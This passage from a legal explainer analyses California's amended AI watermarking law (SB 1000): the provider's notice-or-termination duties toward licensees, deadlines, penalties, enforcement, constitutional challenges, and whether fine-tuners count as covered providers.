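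The Assembly passed the bill 72 to 0 on August 25, with seven members not voting. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 40 to 0 on August 27, though a second entry in the bill's history gives that vote as 39 to 0. The only sizable split was on a procedural vote on August 21, when 55 Assembly members voted to suspend one of the chamber's rules and 17 voted against.

Because of the delay, the 2024 rule applied in August and September. A provider that discovered a violation in mid-September had to revoke the license within 96 hours, even though both houses had already voted without dissent to make revocation optional. Providers with more than a million monthly users also had to meet the manifest disclosure requirement that the Legislature was about to abolish.

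The August amendments dealt with part of this problem. Under the new section 22757.4(c), a civil action brought before SB 1000 took effect "shall not be maintained" if the conduct would no longer violate the Act. A suit over a missing manifest disclosure would therefore have ended on September 30.

The provision gives less certain protection to a provider that failed to revoke a license. If the provider had only sent the licensee a warning in early August, the warning would hardly have mentioned the possible report to the Attorney General, as the new text requires, because that procedure did not yet exist. On a strict reading, the suit could have continued. The provision also does not cover suits filed after September 30 over conduct in the preceding two months. A court might well treat these suits like the earlier ones, since otherwise the state could improve its position by filing late,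 but the text does not settle the question. No lawsuit from those weeks is publicly known, so the question may never matter.

Governor Newsom received the bill on September 2 and signed it on September 30, the last day for a decision. SB 1000 was an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house and takes effect as soon as it becomes law. Without the urgency clause, the new rules would have taken effect on January 1, 2027, and the 96-hour rule would have lasted three more months. The clause cites the need to combat misinformation and fraud and does not mention licensees. The final wording had been public since August 21, but providers and licensees had no transition period after the signing.

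## What providers and licensees must do since September 30, 2026

A provider that learns of a licensee's violation now has to follow the procedure in section 22757.3(b) of the Business and Professions Code. CalMatters reproduces its five paragraphs, which work as follows:

1. A provider that licenses its system must tell the licensee about the licensee's obligations under the Act.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies with the Act, the provider has 72 hours either to terminate the licensee's authorization or to send it a notice.
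3. A licensee that receives the notice must repair the system or stop using it and making it available. It must tell the provider which it did within 96 hours of receiving the notice.
4. If the licensee doesn't reply, or replies that it did neither, the provider must report it to the Attorney General.
5. The provider does not have to monitor or investigate its licensees.

### A dated example

Suppose the design studio from the earlier example removes the generator's watermarking program because it slows the software down. One of the studio's developers mentions this in an email to the model maker, and a support engineer there reads it at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, October 12, 2026. That day is Columbus Day, but the Act sets the deadline in hours and makes no exception for holidays or weekends.

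| Time | The maker sends a notice | The maker terminates | Under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, October 12, 9:00 | Maker discovers the removal | Maker discovers the removal | Maker discovers the removal |
| Thursday, October 15, 9:00 | Last moment to give the notice | Last moment to end the studio's authorization | |
| Friday, October 16, 9:00 | | | Last moment to revoke the license, after which the studio must stop |
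| Monday, October 19, 9:00 | Last moment for the studio to report a repair or a stop | | |
| Afterwards | Maker reports the studio to the Attorney General if the studio did not reply or did neither | No further step under the Act | |

If the maker gives the notice right at its deadline, the studio has until 168 hours after the discovery, up from 96 hours under the 2024 rule.

The studio always has 96 hours from receipt of the notice to report, however quickly the maker acts. If the studio receives the notice at 10:00 on Monday, it must report by 10:00 on Friday, so the whole procedure can take barely longer than revocation used to. Weekends count toward the 96 hours, so a notice that arrives on Thursday morning leaves the studio only two working days before its deadline on Monday morning.

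If the studio reinstalls the watermarking program on Friday, it reports the repair and keeps using the generator. If the repair will take two weeks, it can take the generator offline by Monday, report that it has stopped using it, and go back online when the marking works again. The Act doesn't mention resuming use, but it seems to be allowed, since the studio would still have its license and the repaired system would comply.

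### When the provider grants the license

The provider must notify the licensee of its obligations "when it provides the license". The Act doesn't require a particular form for this notice, so a contract clause, a paragraph in a license file or a message on a download page would probably be enough. The licensee doesn't have to sign or acknowledge anything.

The Act doesn't list the obligations. The only ones it places specifically on licensees apply after a notice of noncompliance, when a licensee must repair the system or stop, and must report within 96 hours. A provider should at least describe these, so that licensees know about the deadline before it starts to run. A careful provider would also mention that a licensee that is itself a covered provider has the ordinary marking duty.

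The licensee rule does not directly forbid removing the disclosure. SB 1000 dropped the mandatory contract term, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces, and did not replace it with a general prohibition. A licensee that is not a covered provider can therefore remove the disclosure without breaking the Act, as long as it repairs the system or stops when it receives a notice.

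A provider that wants more protection can still put the old term in its contracts. Terms that providers added in August to comply with the 2024 rule also remain in their contracts unless the parties change them. A licensee with such a contract could lose its license for breach even though the Act would have let the provider send a notice instead.

Licenses granted before September 30 probably don't need a notice of obligations. The duty arises when the provider grants the license, and California courts generally presume that a new statute applies only from its effective date unless the Legislature indicates otherwise. SB 1000 has a transitional rule for pending lawsuits but none for existing licenses.

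Renewing a license, or licensing a new version of the model, arguably creates a new license that needs a notice. Each download under a public license may also create one, so publishers should add the notice to their download pages, even for models they released years ago. Providers with ordinary business customers can avoid having to decide which licenses are new by emailing the notice to every customer.

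The rest of the procedure applies regardless of the license's date. A 2025 licensee that receives a notice of noncompliance has the same 96 hours as a new licensee. It probably cannot object that nobody told it about its obligations when it took the license, because its duty to repair or stop depends only on the later notice.

### What the provider must know

The Act does not define "knows", but the word most naturally means actual knowledge. If the duty also covered violations that a provider *should* have known about, providers would in effect have to check on their licensees, which paragraph (5) exempts them from doing. According to Morrison Foerster, SB 1000 did not change the duty to act on known violations.

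An unmarked picture from the studio's app does not give the provider all the facts it has to know, because a user may have taken a screenshot or a social network may have stripped the metadata. Even if the provider is sure the picture left the app unmarked, it may not know whether the studio changed the system or had a server fault that day. In the example, the provider learns all of this from the developer's email, which names the studio and describes the change.

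It is less clear whether a provider must act when it knows the facts but misjudges the law. For example, the maker might know that the studio has replaced the watermark with one of its own design, but wrongly believe that the Act allows this. The maker would probably have to act, because laws that depend on knowledge usually require a person to know the facts, not their legal effect.

General agency law usually attributes to a company what its employees learn on the job, so the 72 hours in the example probably began when the support engineer read the email, not when the legal department heard about it on Wednesday. A provider can reduce the risk of missing the deadline by telling support and sales staff where to forward such messages.

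The Act allows a provider to leave a vague tip without investigating it. The provider is in a weaker position if it leaves a detailed complaint unopened so that it can deny knowing about it, because courts in other areas of law often treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it.

A provider also cannot close every channel for complaints, because section 22757.2(b) requires it to collect user feedback on how well its verification tool works. If users complain that the tool recognizes none of the pictures from the studio's app, the provider has evidence about the studio that it never asked for. The complaints alone may not amount to knowledge, but they become harder to dismiss as they grow more specific.

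Still, the rule gives providers a reason not to test their licensees' apps. A provider that tests them every month will sometimes find violations and have to act on them within 72 hours, a duty it would avoid by never testing.

Paragraph (5) limits only the licensee rule, because it covers what "this subdivision" requires. The provider's basic duty to mark content is in subdivision (a) and applies to content from "the covered provider's GenAI system". If the studio's altered copy still counts as the provider's system, the provider could in theory be liable for every unmarked sofa picture, even those it didn't know about. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes TechNet's unsuccessful request for a business-to-business exemption, which reflected a similar worry.

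The better reading is that the licensee rule alone governs a provider's responsibility for what a licensee has changed. It would make little sense to give a provider 72 hours to respond and excuse it from investigating if the provider were already breaking the law each time the licensee produced a picture.

### When the 72 hours begin

The deadline runs from "discovering the licensee's action", and a provider may discover the action before it knows that anything is wrong. Suppose a provider learns on Monday that a licensee has swapped the model's decoder, but doesn't learn until Friday that the new decoder produces no watermark. If the deadline ran from the discovery of the swap, it would have passed on Thursday, before the provider had any duty to act. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the "action" as the whole violation, so that the deadline would run from Friday.

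If the provider learned about the missing watermark on Wednesday, it would have one day to act under the strict reading and three under the more sensible one. A cautious provider would use the earlier deadline, since sending a notice takes little effort.

Violations discovered in the last days of September raise a similar problem. A provider that discovered a violation at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, September 28 had until Friday under the 2024 rule. If the new rule applied, the provider had only until Thursday, the day after the Governor signed SB 1000. For a violation discovered on Sunday morning, the 72 hours ended on the morning of the signing. A court could hardly hold a provider to a deadline that may have expired before the law existed, and might count the 72 hours from September 30 instead.

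### Identifiable licensees

The ordinary meaning of "identifiable" covers both licensees the provider already knows and those whose identity it could work out. But the provider has no duty to inquire, so the term is best read as covering licensees the provider can identify from information it already has.

A customer with a signed contract is clearly identifiable, and so is a company named in the provider's download records. Someone recorded only by an IP address probably isn't, because identifying them would take an investigation and perhaps a court order.

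A pseudonymous account on a hosting platform is harder to classify. The provider may be able to give the notice by messaging the account, but if the owner ignored the message, a report to the Attorney General could contain little more than a username. The account probably should count as "identifiable", at least where the provider can reach it, because that word seems meant to excuse providers from steps they cannot take.

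A provider may also know all its licensees without knowing which one broke the rules. If a provider has licensed its generator to 40 companies and finds an unmarked copy on a file-sharing site, any of the 40 could have altered it. The provider has no duty to investigate, and it doesn't have to act until it learns which licensee was responsible.

### What counts as a modification

The licensee itself must have modified the system. If the studio removes the watermarking program and passes its version to the furniture chain, the chain is using an unmarked system that it did not modify. Even if the chain has its own license from the maker, its use of the altered version does not clearly oblige the maker to send the chain a notice, and the maker would have to deal with the studio instead.

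A studio that destroys a learned watermark through fine-tuning has modified the system, whether or not it meant to remove the watermark. If the loss was accidental, the notice may be useful because the studio might not have known the watermark was gone.

The modification must also have caused the noncompliance. If the maker releases an update that breaks the watermark, a studio that installs it hasn't made the system noncompliant in any ordinary sense. If a new industry standard replaces the one the disclosure follows, a system may become outdated without anyone modifying it.

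The licensee rule is hard to apply when the system didn't comply in the form the licensee received. For example, a maker might add signed metadata on its own servers but deliver only the weights, which don't mark content by themselves. A licensee that runs those weights unchanged has removed nothing, and the system can't "no longer" comply if it didn't comply on arrival. The rule probably doesn't apply in that case, and the more obvious question is whether the maker has met its own duty to mark content.

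If the maker delivers the marking program with the weights and the studio leaves the program out, the studio has probably modified the system, assuming the law treats marking software as part of the system.

### From capability to compliance

The current test is whether the system "no longer complies with this chapter". This is broader than the 2024 test of capability in at least two ways.

First, compliance now depends on what the system does as well as what it could do. If the studio adds a button that lets its customers turn off the watermark, the system becomes noncompliant because some of its pictures will lack the disclosure.

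A disclosure with incorrect information is another example. The Act requires a disclosure to give the name and "version information" of the system that made the picture. If the studio heavily fine-tunes version 3 of the generator and its pictures still carry the label "version 3", the label arguably describes the wrong system. SB 1000 changed "version number" to "version information", which leaves room for a label such as "version 3, modified". Treating every small adjustment as a violation would be harsh, but a licensee can easily avoid the risk by updating the label.

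Second, "this chapter" covers the whole Act, while the 2024 test concerned only the latent disclosure. Some of the Act's other duties concern how people use the system. A provider that relies on a third-party verification tool must make that tool clearly accessible through its system's interface. A provider also may not require more personal information for access to its system than is strictly necessary to comply with the Act.

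Suppose the maker's interface links to such a tool, and the studio builds a new interface without the link. Or suppose the studio makes users enter a phone number before they can generate a picture. On the broad reading, either change makes the system noncompliant, and the maker has to act once it knows of the change.

Under the narrower reading, these are the provider's duties, so a licensee can't violate them through its interface. This reading seems better because a "system" that complies is most naturally one that marks its output properly. But the Legislature replaced a reference to the disclosure with one to the entire chapter, and a court might read that change literally. Keeping the link takes a licensee almost no effort. The limit on personal information is more of a problem for businesses that require customers to register.

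The wider test also includes the Act's exceptions. If the studio turns the generator into a system that produces only text, it can drop the marking, because the Act does not require a disclosure in text. Until January 1, 2029, it can also drop the marking if it turns the generator into a system whose primary function is assistive technology.

A licensee might also argue that its faster, smaller version cannot watermark its pictures, and that the marking duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". This argument has some force if the licensee can show that no available method works on the new version, but it is weak if the original system marked its pictures without difficulty and the licensee dropped the marking for convenience.

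### Terminating or sending a notice

The provider chooses between termination and notice. A licensee is entitled to a chance to repair the system only if its contract provides one. If the contract allows the licensee 30 days to fix any breach, the provider may be unable to terminate within 72 hours without breaching the contract, but it can still comply with the Act by sending the notice.

The notice must state that the licensee is not in compliance and that the Act requires the provider to report to the Attorney General if the licensee does not do what paragraph (3) requires. Morrison Foerster summarizes the second item as the licensee's "reporting obligations", which could suggest the licensee's duty to report back to the provider. A careful notice covers both the provider's report to the Attorney General and the licensee's report to the provider.

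The provider's notice does not have to describe the defect, explain that the licensee can either repair the system or stop, or mention the 96 hours. A notice that states only the noncompliance and a possible report might be enough. But a provider that wants the licensee to solve the problem should describe what it found, preferably with an example picture, and give the exact time by which it needs an answer.

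A notice that leaves out the Attorney General is riskier. The licensee's duty begins when it "receives a notice under paragraph (2)", so the licensee could argue that an incomplete notice does not trigger that duty. If that argument succeeded, the provider would have failed to act within 72 hours, and the licensee might have no deadline.

The Act does not require the notice to be in writing. A phone call that covered both items might be enough, but the provider would have trouble proving what it said and when. It is also unclear whether an email counts as received when it arrives or when somebody opens it. Providers can deal with this by naming a contact address in the license and agreeing when a message to it counts as received.

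The provider should send the notice even if the licensee repairs the system first. Suppose the provider phones the licensee on Monday about a missing watermark, and the licensee restores it on Tuesday. The provider still knows that the licensee made a modification that broke the rules, and its duty arose from that knowledge on Monday. It could argue that the duty ended once the system complied again, but it is safer to email the notice, and the licensee can reply in a sentence.

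### What the licensee must do within 96 hours

The clearest drafting problem in the procedure is that, read strictly, it sets no deadline for the licensee's repair. Paragraph (3) requires the licensee to repair the system or stop both using it and making it available, then adds that the licensee "shall report which of those actions it took" to the provider "within 96 hours of receipt of the notice". The time limit follows the duty to report, so on that reading it applies only to the report.

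Morrison Foerster reads the law as giving the licensee the same 96 hours to repair the system or stop, and to report what it did. This is the better reading because the licensee has to report an action that it "took", and it cannot truthfully report a repair it hasn't made.

The strict reading would give the licensee little practical benefit. If the studio replied on Saturday that it expected to repair the system in two weeks and would keep the app running until then, the maker would know from that reply that the studio had neither repaired the system nor stopped using it. The maker would then have to report the studio to the Attorney General. At most, the studio might later argue in court that its time to repair had not run out.

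A licensee that stops must no longer use the system or make it available, and this covers any "copy or modified version". Taken literally, this would require the studio to shut down an untouched, properly marked copy of the generator along with its altered one. The studio can avoid this by withdrawing the altered version and going back to the original, then reporting a repair. The licensed system would then comply again, as the Act requires.

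The reference to copies does not clearly cover versions that other businesses already run. If the studio hosts the generator for the furniture chain, the studio has to mark the chain's pictures or switch the service off. If the chain runs its own copy, the studio only has to stop supplying new copies. The studio has no express duty to mark pictures it has already sold.

The licensee does not have to prove the repair, and the provider does not have to test it. If the licensee falsely reports a repair, the duty to inform the Attorney General does not clearly arise, because the provider has received a report and nothing in it indicates that the licensee did nothing. If the provider later learns the truth, it should probably treat that as a new discovery and send a second notice or terminate within 72 hours. The licensee's failure to repair the system violates paragraph (3) regardless of what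 it reported.

The Act also has no procedure for a licensee that thinks the provider is wrong. Suppose the provider's verification tool is faulty and the licensee's pictures carry a working watermark. If the licensee replies that it changed nothing because nothing was wrong, that reply, taken literally, means it neither repaired the system nor stopped, and the provider might think it has to report the licensee.

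The studio's best answer is that the notice was never valid, because the provider can give one only if the licensee has made the system noncompliant. The studio should send evidence, such as marked files directly from its servers, and ask the provider to withdraw the notice before the 96 hours end. If the provider refuses, the studio can make the same argument to the Attorney General.

### The provider's report to the Attorney General

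The Act requires the Attorney General to set up a way to receive providers' reports. It sets no deadline for sending them, though it sets deadlines in hours for the provider's first response and the licensee's reply. A court would probably expect the provider to report within a reasonable time. Since providers must make their first decision within 72 hours, waiting several weeks to send a short report would be hard to justify. A provider that reports within three days of the missed deadline should be reasonably safe.

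If the studio restores the watermark on Sunday but doesn't tell the maker until Monday afternoon, its reply misses the 9:00 deadline by a few hours. The maker did not receive the report that paragraph (3) requires, so on a strict reading it must report the studio even though the problem is over. The safer course is to make the report and state that the studio repaired the system on time.

The duty to report also remains if the maker terminates the studio's authorization after the studio ignores the notice, because paragraph (4) has no exception for termination at that stage.

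The provider has to report only the licensee's failure to respond properly to the notice. The Attorney General therefore won't learn about violations that licensees fix in time, unless somebody volunteers the information. A licensee could remove the disclosure several times a year, restore it after each notice, and never appear in a report.

### If the provider terminates instead

A provider that chooses to terminate has no further duties under the procedure. It does not have to explain its decision, give the licensee time to respond or inform the Attorney General. In the example, the maker could end the studio's authorization on Monday afternoon.

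However, the studio may have fewer duties than if it had received a notice. The August amendments replaced the duty to stop after termination with one that begins with a notice. If the provider terminates the license without a notice, the licensee rule does not expressly require the licensee to stop.

Other things may still stop the studio. If the generator runs on the maker's servers, the maker can shut off access. If the studio has its own copy, the contract may require it to delete the copy when the license ends. Copying or adapting software without a license can also infringe copyright, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which an automated training process produces. If the studio offers its version to the public, it may also have its own marking duty as a covered provider.

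Without the old sentence, the state has no rule to enforce against a licensee that keeps using a system after its authorization ends, and a court will be reluctant to read a duty back into the Act after the Legislature removed it. The sentence was unnecessary only as between the maker and the studio, because ending the studio's authorization already means that it may not use the system. The effect is strange, since the more severe response leaves the licensee with fewer obligations to the state.

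Termination therefore works best for systems that the provider hosts. If the licensee has its own copy, a notice is usually the stronger choice, because it creates a legal duty to repair the system or stop and leads to a report if the licensee does neither. It is also the only choice likely to work under an irrevocable license.

A provider that wants to end the relationship can both terminate the license and send the notice, but the order matters. If the provider terminates first, the studio could reply that it is no longer a "licensee" and that the notice doesn't bind it. If the provider sends the notice first, the studio is still a licensee when it receives the notice, and its duty to repair the system or stop should survive the later termination.

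## Penalties and enforcement

A licensee that ignores its provider's notice can now owe the state a civil penalty, which it probably could not under the 2024 rule. Section 22757.4 of the Business and Professions Code, which CalMatters reproduces as amended, makes "a violator of this chapter" liable for $5,000 per violation. SB 1000 deleted the separate, lighter remedy against licensees and gave them duties of their own, so a licensee that breaks those duties now seems to count as a violator.

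The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty. The Act does not name district attorneys, who bring many of California's consumer protection cases. A winning plaintiff also recovers reasonable attorney's fees and costs, but the Act does not award fees to a winning defendant. The Act does not expressly let private persons sue, and California courts generally do not infer such a right without clear signs that the Legislature intended one.

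The Act sets no time limit for these suits. California's general one-year limit for suits by the state over statutory penalties probably applies.

Because the penalty is fixed, the Act does not let a judge reduce it for a small business. The state constitution may still limit it. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a $17,300 penalty that had built up at $100 a day against a landlord who cut off a tenant's utilities. A two-person company facing months of daily penalties could make a similar argument.

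### Counting violations

Each day that a covered provider, large online platform or capture device manufacturer (a maker of cameras, phones or other recording devices) violates the Act counts as a separate violation. A covered provider that leaves the latent disclosure out of its pictures for 30 days owes $150,000 (30 × $5,000). A provider owes the same if it knows about a licensee's violation and does nothing for 30 days after its 72-hour deadline passes.

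A prosecutor might argue that each unmarked picture, rather than each day, counts as a violation, but counting by the day would then have little purpose. Under that reading, the maker of a generator that produces 1,000 unmarked pictures a day would owe $5 million a day.

The penalty is less clear when a provider fails to meet its obligations to several licensees at once. Suppose a provider with 40 new licensees tells them about their obligations 30 days late. It would owe $150,000 if each day counts once, and $6 million if each licensee counts separately. The clause refers to each day that a provider is "in violation of this chapter", which favors the lower figure.

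The daily clause does not mention licensees. Suppose the design studio receives a notice, never replies, and keeps running its unmarked generator for 30 days after its 96 hours run out. It sells 1,000 pictures in that time. If the studio is only a licensee and not also a covered provider, its penalty depends on the method of counting:

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
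| The failure to comply with the notice | 1 | $5,000 |
| Failing to repair or stop, and failing to report | 2 | $10,000 |
| Each day | 30 | $150,000 |
| Each unmarked picture | 1,000 | $5 million |

One of the two lowest figures is probably right. Courts usually assume that a statute naming three groups excludes everyone else. Counting pictures also fits badly with a licensee's duty, which is to repair the system or stop and then report, not to mark each picture.

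The state has some arguments for counting by the day. The Legislature wrote the current list in AB 853 in 2025, when licensees faced only an injunction and didn't need to be on it. The same bill gave hosting platforms a new duty but also left them off the list, so the drafting may have been careless. The California Legislature's floor analysis of SB 1000 from May 2026 describes each day in violation as a separate violation, without limiting this to the three groups. But that sentence summarizes the law as it stood four months before licensees received their current duties, and a court is unlikely to rely on a summary to multiply a penalty by 30.

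Even without the daily clause, a court could also treat a continuing failure as a new violation every day. California courts have some freedom to decide what counts as one violation when a statute doesn't define it. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person deceived. That approach is harder to apply here because the Act does define what counts as one violation, though not for licensees.

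If the lower figures are right, a studio that removes the watermark may owe $10,000 in total, while a maker that knows about the removal and fails to act owes $5,000 a day. A studio with a profitable app might decide to pay rather than comply. It has less reason to do so if it is also a covered provider, because it then owes $5,000 a day from its first day of unmarked pictures instead of only after the notice.

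### Injunctions

The old clause let the state seek an injunction against a licensee that kept using a system after revocation. The Act no longer mentions injunctions. This matters most for enforcement against licensees, since a one-time penalty may not make them stop using the system.

The state can probably still get an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 et seq.). That law lets courts stop any "unlawful" business practice, which includes violations of almost any other statute. A studio that ignores a notice is breaking the Act, so the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to repair the system or shut it down. Under the same law, the state can also seek up to $2,500 per violation, on top of penalties under other laws, and has four years to sue.

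The studio could object that the Legislature deliberately removed injunctions, but nothing in the bill's history explains the deletion. Remedies under the Unfair Competition Law are available in addition to those under other laws unless another statute expressly says otherwise. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that statute. The case concerned a federal law and private plaintiffs, but its reasoning favors the state here.

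This route has limits:

- District attorneys can use it, but most city attorneys outside the largest cities cannot. A small city's attorney could therefore sue the studio for $5,000 and be unable to seek the order that would stop it.
- It does not provide for attorney's fees, which the old injunction clause did.
- It needs an unlawful act. If the maker terminated the studio's license without sending a notice, the studio may have no duty under the Act to stop, and the state would need some other law to rely on.

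Private persons can also seek injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law if they lost money or property because of the violation. A customer who paid extra for pictures that were supposed to carry a disclosure might qualify, but someone who was fooled by an unmarked picture and lost no money or property would not.

### Suits over conduct before September 30, 2026

Section 22757.4(c) ends earlier suits over conduct that the amended Act allows, which helps licensees as well as providers. A licensee now has to stop using a generator only after receiving a notice of noncompliance, so if the state had sued a licensee in September for using one after revocation, the suit would probably have ended on September 30.

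A suit against a provider that left out the latent disclosure would continue, since both versions of the Act require one. That provider could owe at most $295,000 for the 59 days before the change, counting one violation per day.

California courts have long held that when the Legislature repeals a statutory penalty without preserving existing claims, the repeal ends any claim that has not reached a final judgment. This rule may help defendants in suits filed after September 30 over earlier conduct. For example, it would probably protect a provider sued now for failing to offer a manifest disclosure in August.

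### False claims about assistive technology

A covered provider that falsely presents its system as designed primarily to function as assistive technology faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation under the new section 22757.4.1. The same officials can sue, and a winning plaintiff recovers its fees. Providers have an incentive to make this false claim because genuine assistive systems are exempt from the Act until 2029.

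This penalty also accrues daily. A company that spends 30 days advertising an ordinary voice generator as a speech aid owes $1.5 million. If the generator's audio also lacks the latent disclosure, the company owes another $150,000, because a false label does not make the system exempt.

The daily clause contains a small drafting error. It refers to each day that a provider violates "this section", but section 22757.4.1 only sets the penalty, and the prohibition is in section 22757.3(d). A defendant could argue that the daily count therefore never starts, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the clause with no effect.

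The prohibition applies only to covered providers, so if the studio is not one, it cannot owe the $50,000, even if it makes the false claim in its own advertising. Ordinary false advertising law could still apply.

The larger penalty for these false claims expires on January 1, 2029. Section 22757.4(d), which has no end date, excludes them from the ordinary $5,000 penalty, so from then on the Act will prohibit them without a penalty. This gap should matter little in practice, because the exemption ends on the same day and the latent disclosure must indicate from that date whether a system is primarily assistive. A provider that gives a false answer in that disclosure violates the marking duty, which carries the ordinary penalty.

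### Enforcement to December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, there was no publicly known reporting channel, lawsuit or settlement under the Act, and no publicly known federal action or constitutional challenge that names it.

The Act sets no deadline for the Attorney General to create the reporting channel. A provider's duty to report does not depend on the channel, so a provider with an unresponsive licensee should write to the Attorney General's office and keep proof of delivery. The office already has a web page where businesses report data breaches, and a similar page would work for these reports.

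The Act does not specify what a report must contain, and it does not make reports confidential. A provider's report should identify the licensee, describe the modification, and include the notice and its date. It should leave out trade secrets where possible, because state records may become public unless an exemption applies. The Attorney General has no duty to investigate or answer a report.

The state has not planned for a large enforcement program. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected no significant cost from the bill. That estimate dates from April, before the reporting duty existed.

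Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against AI companies on other matters. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), published the day Governor Newsom signed SB 1000, announced a subpoena to OpenAI and described the office's broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta then sued OpenAI on November 15. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes the main allegation, that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. That case is about safety, so it reveals little about how the office will treat a missing watermark. Two months is also a short time to investigate a violation and file suit.

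### Possible challenges

The federal government has been looking for state AI laws to challenge. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, describes an executive order from President Trump that calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The US Department of Justice set up an AI Litigation Task Force under that order on January 9, 2026. The Commerce Department had until March 11 to identify "onerous" state laws but had not done so by June.

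California's Act has drawn the kind of criticism the order encourages. AFTF, an advocacy group, cited SB 942 as an example of how one state can in practice regulate AI across the country, because companies build their products around California's rules. On its own, this is a weak constitutional argument. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court declined to strike down a California law solely for affecting how businesses in other states operated.

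A First Amendment challenge is more likely, since the Act makes companies attach information to the content their systems produce. The AI company xAI has already made this kind of argument in a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law, which it also claims burdens interstate commerce and is too vague. The US Department of Justice asked to join the lawsuit on April 24, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

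xAI has also sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. A federal district court refused to block that law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports California's defense on appeal, which is that transparency for the public is "an important governmental interest". The state would presumably defend this Act in the same way, so the appeal could matter for it too.

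This Act should be somewhat easier to defend because a provider's name, a version and a date are plain facts, and less commercially sensitive than a description of training data. The disclosure is also invisible to anyone who just looks at the picture.

The licensee rule requires a provider to report its customer to the state, which a court might regard as more serious compelled speech than requiring a watermark. A provider could also argue that the rule is too vague to support penalties of $5,000 a day because the Act does not define "identifiable". That argument would be strongest for a provider that knows only the licensee's username, and weak for one that has a signed contract with the licensee.

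## Fine-tuners and publishers of open-weight models

A business that fine-tunes someone else's image generator and offers the result to the public in California is probably both a licensee and a covered provider. It is a licensee because it uses the generator under the maker's license, and it is also a covered provider if fine-tuning counts as producing a generative AI system. Nothing in the Act prevents a business from being both.

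A covered provider must mark its pictures, offer a verification tool, and tell its own licensees about their obligations, all from the first day. A business that is only a licensee has no duties under the Act until it receives a notice of noncompliance.

### No minimum number of users

The two roles rarely overlapped under the 2024 law, because a covered provider's system needed more than one million monthly visitors or users. The law firm Cooley (2024) pointed out that these users could be anywhere in the world, as long as the system was available in California. A generator with 1.2 million monthly users was therefore covered even if only 5,000 of them lived in California.

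SB 1000 deleted the threshold without replacing it, so the Act has no exception for hobbyists, students or nonprofits. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its April 2026 analysis that the deletion was meant to extend the Act to people who modify open-source systems.

The newly covered small makers came under the Act on the day the Governor signed SB 1000, while large companies had almost two years to prepare. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that Senator Becker said at a press conference on August 3 that the long wait before the 2024 law took effect was meant to ensure that companies could implement it.

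The system must also be "publicly accessible" in California, a term the Act does not define. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* argues that a fine-tuned model in a public repository meets this test if someone in the state can download it. This is probably right, because the Act's definition of a hosting platform treats downloading weights as a way for California residents to obtain a system. The publisher does not have to live in California, although the state would have trouble collecting a penalty from a hobbyist abroad.

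### Whether fine-tuning "produces" a system

The Act does not mention fine-tuning, so a court would have to decide whether someone who fine-tunes a model "otherwise produces" a generative AI system.

The words "otherwise produces" are broad, and a fine-tuned model has new weights, makes different pictures and often has its own name. The definition of a generative AI system also suggests that the fine-tuned model is a different system. It describes AI whose output emulates "the structure and characteristics of the system's training data", and the studio's version draws sofas like those in the studio's own photographs, so its training data differ from the original's.

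The committee's explanation also supports the view that modifying a model counts as producing one. Otherwise, deleting the threshold would not have reached the people the committee had in mind. Even GitHub and its partners, who campaigned against the licensee rule, accepted that the law covers these people.

The best argument that "produces" in SB 942 does not cover fine-tuning comes from AB 2013, California's training-data law, which Newsom signed the same month, September 2024. AB 2013 defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and it expressly lists fine-tuning as a possible substantial modification. If "produces" already included fine-tuning, AB 2013 would hardly have needed the extra words. Legislators left those words out of SB 942 and did not add them in 2026.

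SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the largest models, is a weaker comparison. According to ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*, SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning toward the threshold that brings a developer under the law. This shows that the Legislature can mention fine-tuning when it wants to, but SB 53 mentions it to measure how much computing went into a model, not to decide who made it.

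A fine-tuner could also argue that an altered model is the maker's system, not a new one, because the licensee rule describes a licensee as having "modified a licensed GenAI system" and refers to a "modified version" of it. But the altered model can be both, just as a translation of a novel is both a version of the original and something the translator produced.

A person who changes what a model generates and offers the result to the public is probably a covered provider. The committee's statement is direct evidence of the 2026 amendment's purpose, while the comparison with AB 2013 depends on an inference from a different law. But no court has decided the question, and a judge who gives little weight to committee analyses could reasonably conclude otherwise.

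Some changes to a model are too slight to count as producing a system. Someone who uploads an unaltered copy has only distributed the model. It's harder to classify someone who converts the weights to a smaller numerical format so that the model runs on a laptop, because this creates a new file that generates nearly the same pictures.

Many hobbyists publish an *adapter*, a small file of adjustments that works only with the original weights, instead of a full model. An adapter cannot generate a picture alone, so its publisher has a good argument that it is not a generative AI system. Accepting that argument would be awkward, because two hobbyists who trained on the same photographs would have different duties if one published an adapter and the other a full model. A court might therefore look at what the adapter and the original model do together.

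### How the rules apply to different fine-tuners

| Fine-tuner | Covered provider? | Duty to mark content | Effect of a notice from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who publishes an image model | Probably | Yes, as far as technically feasible | Must repair the model or stop |
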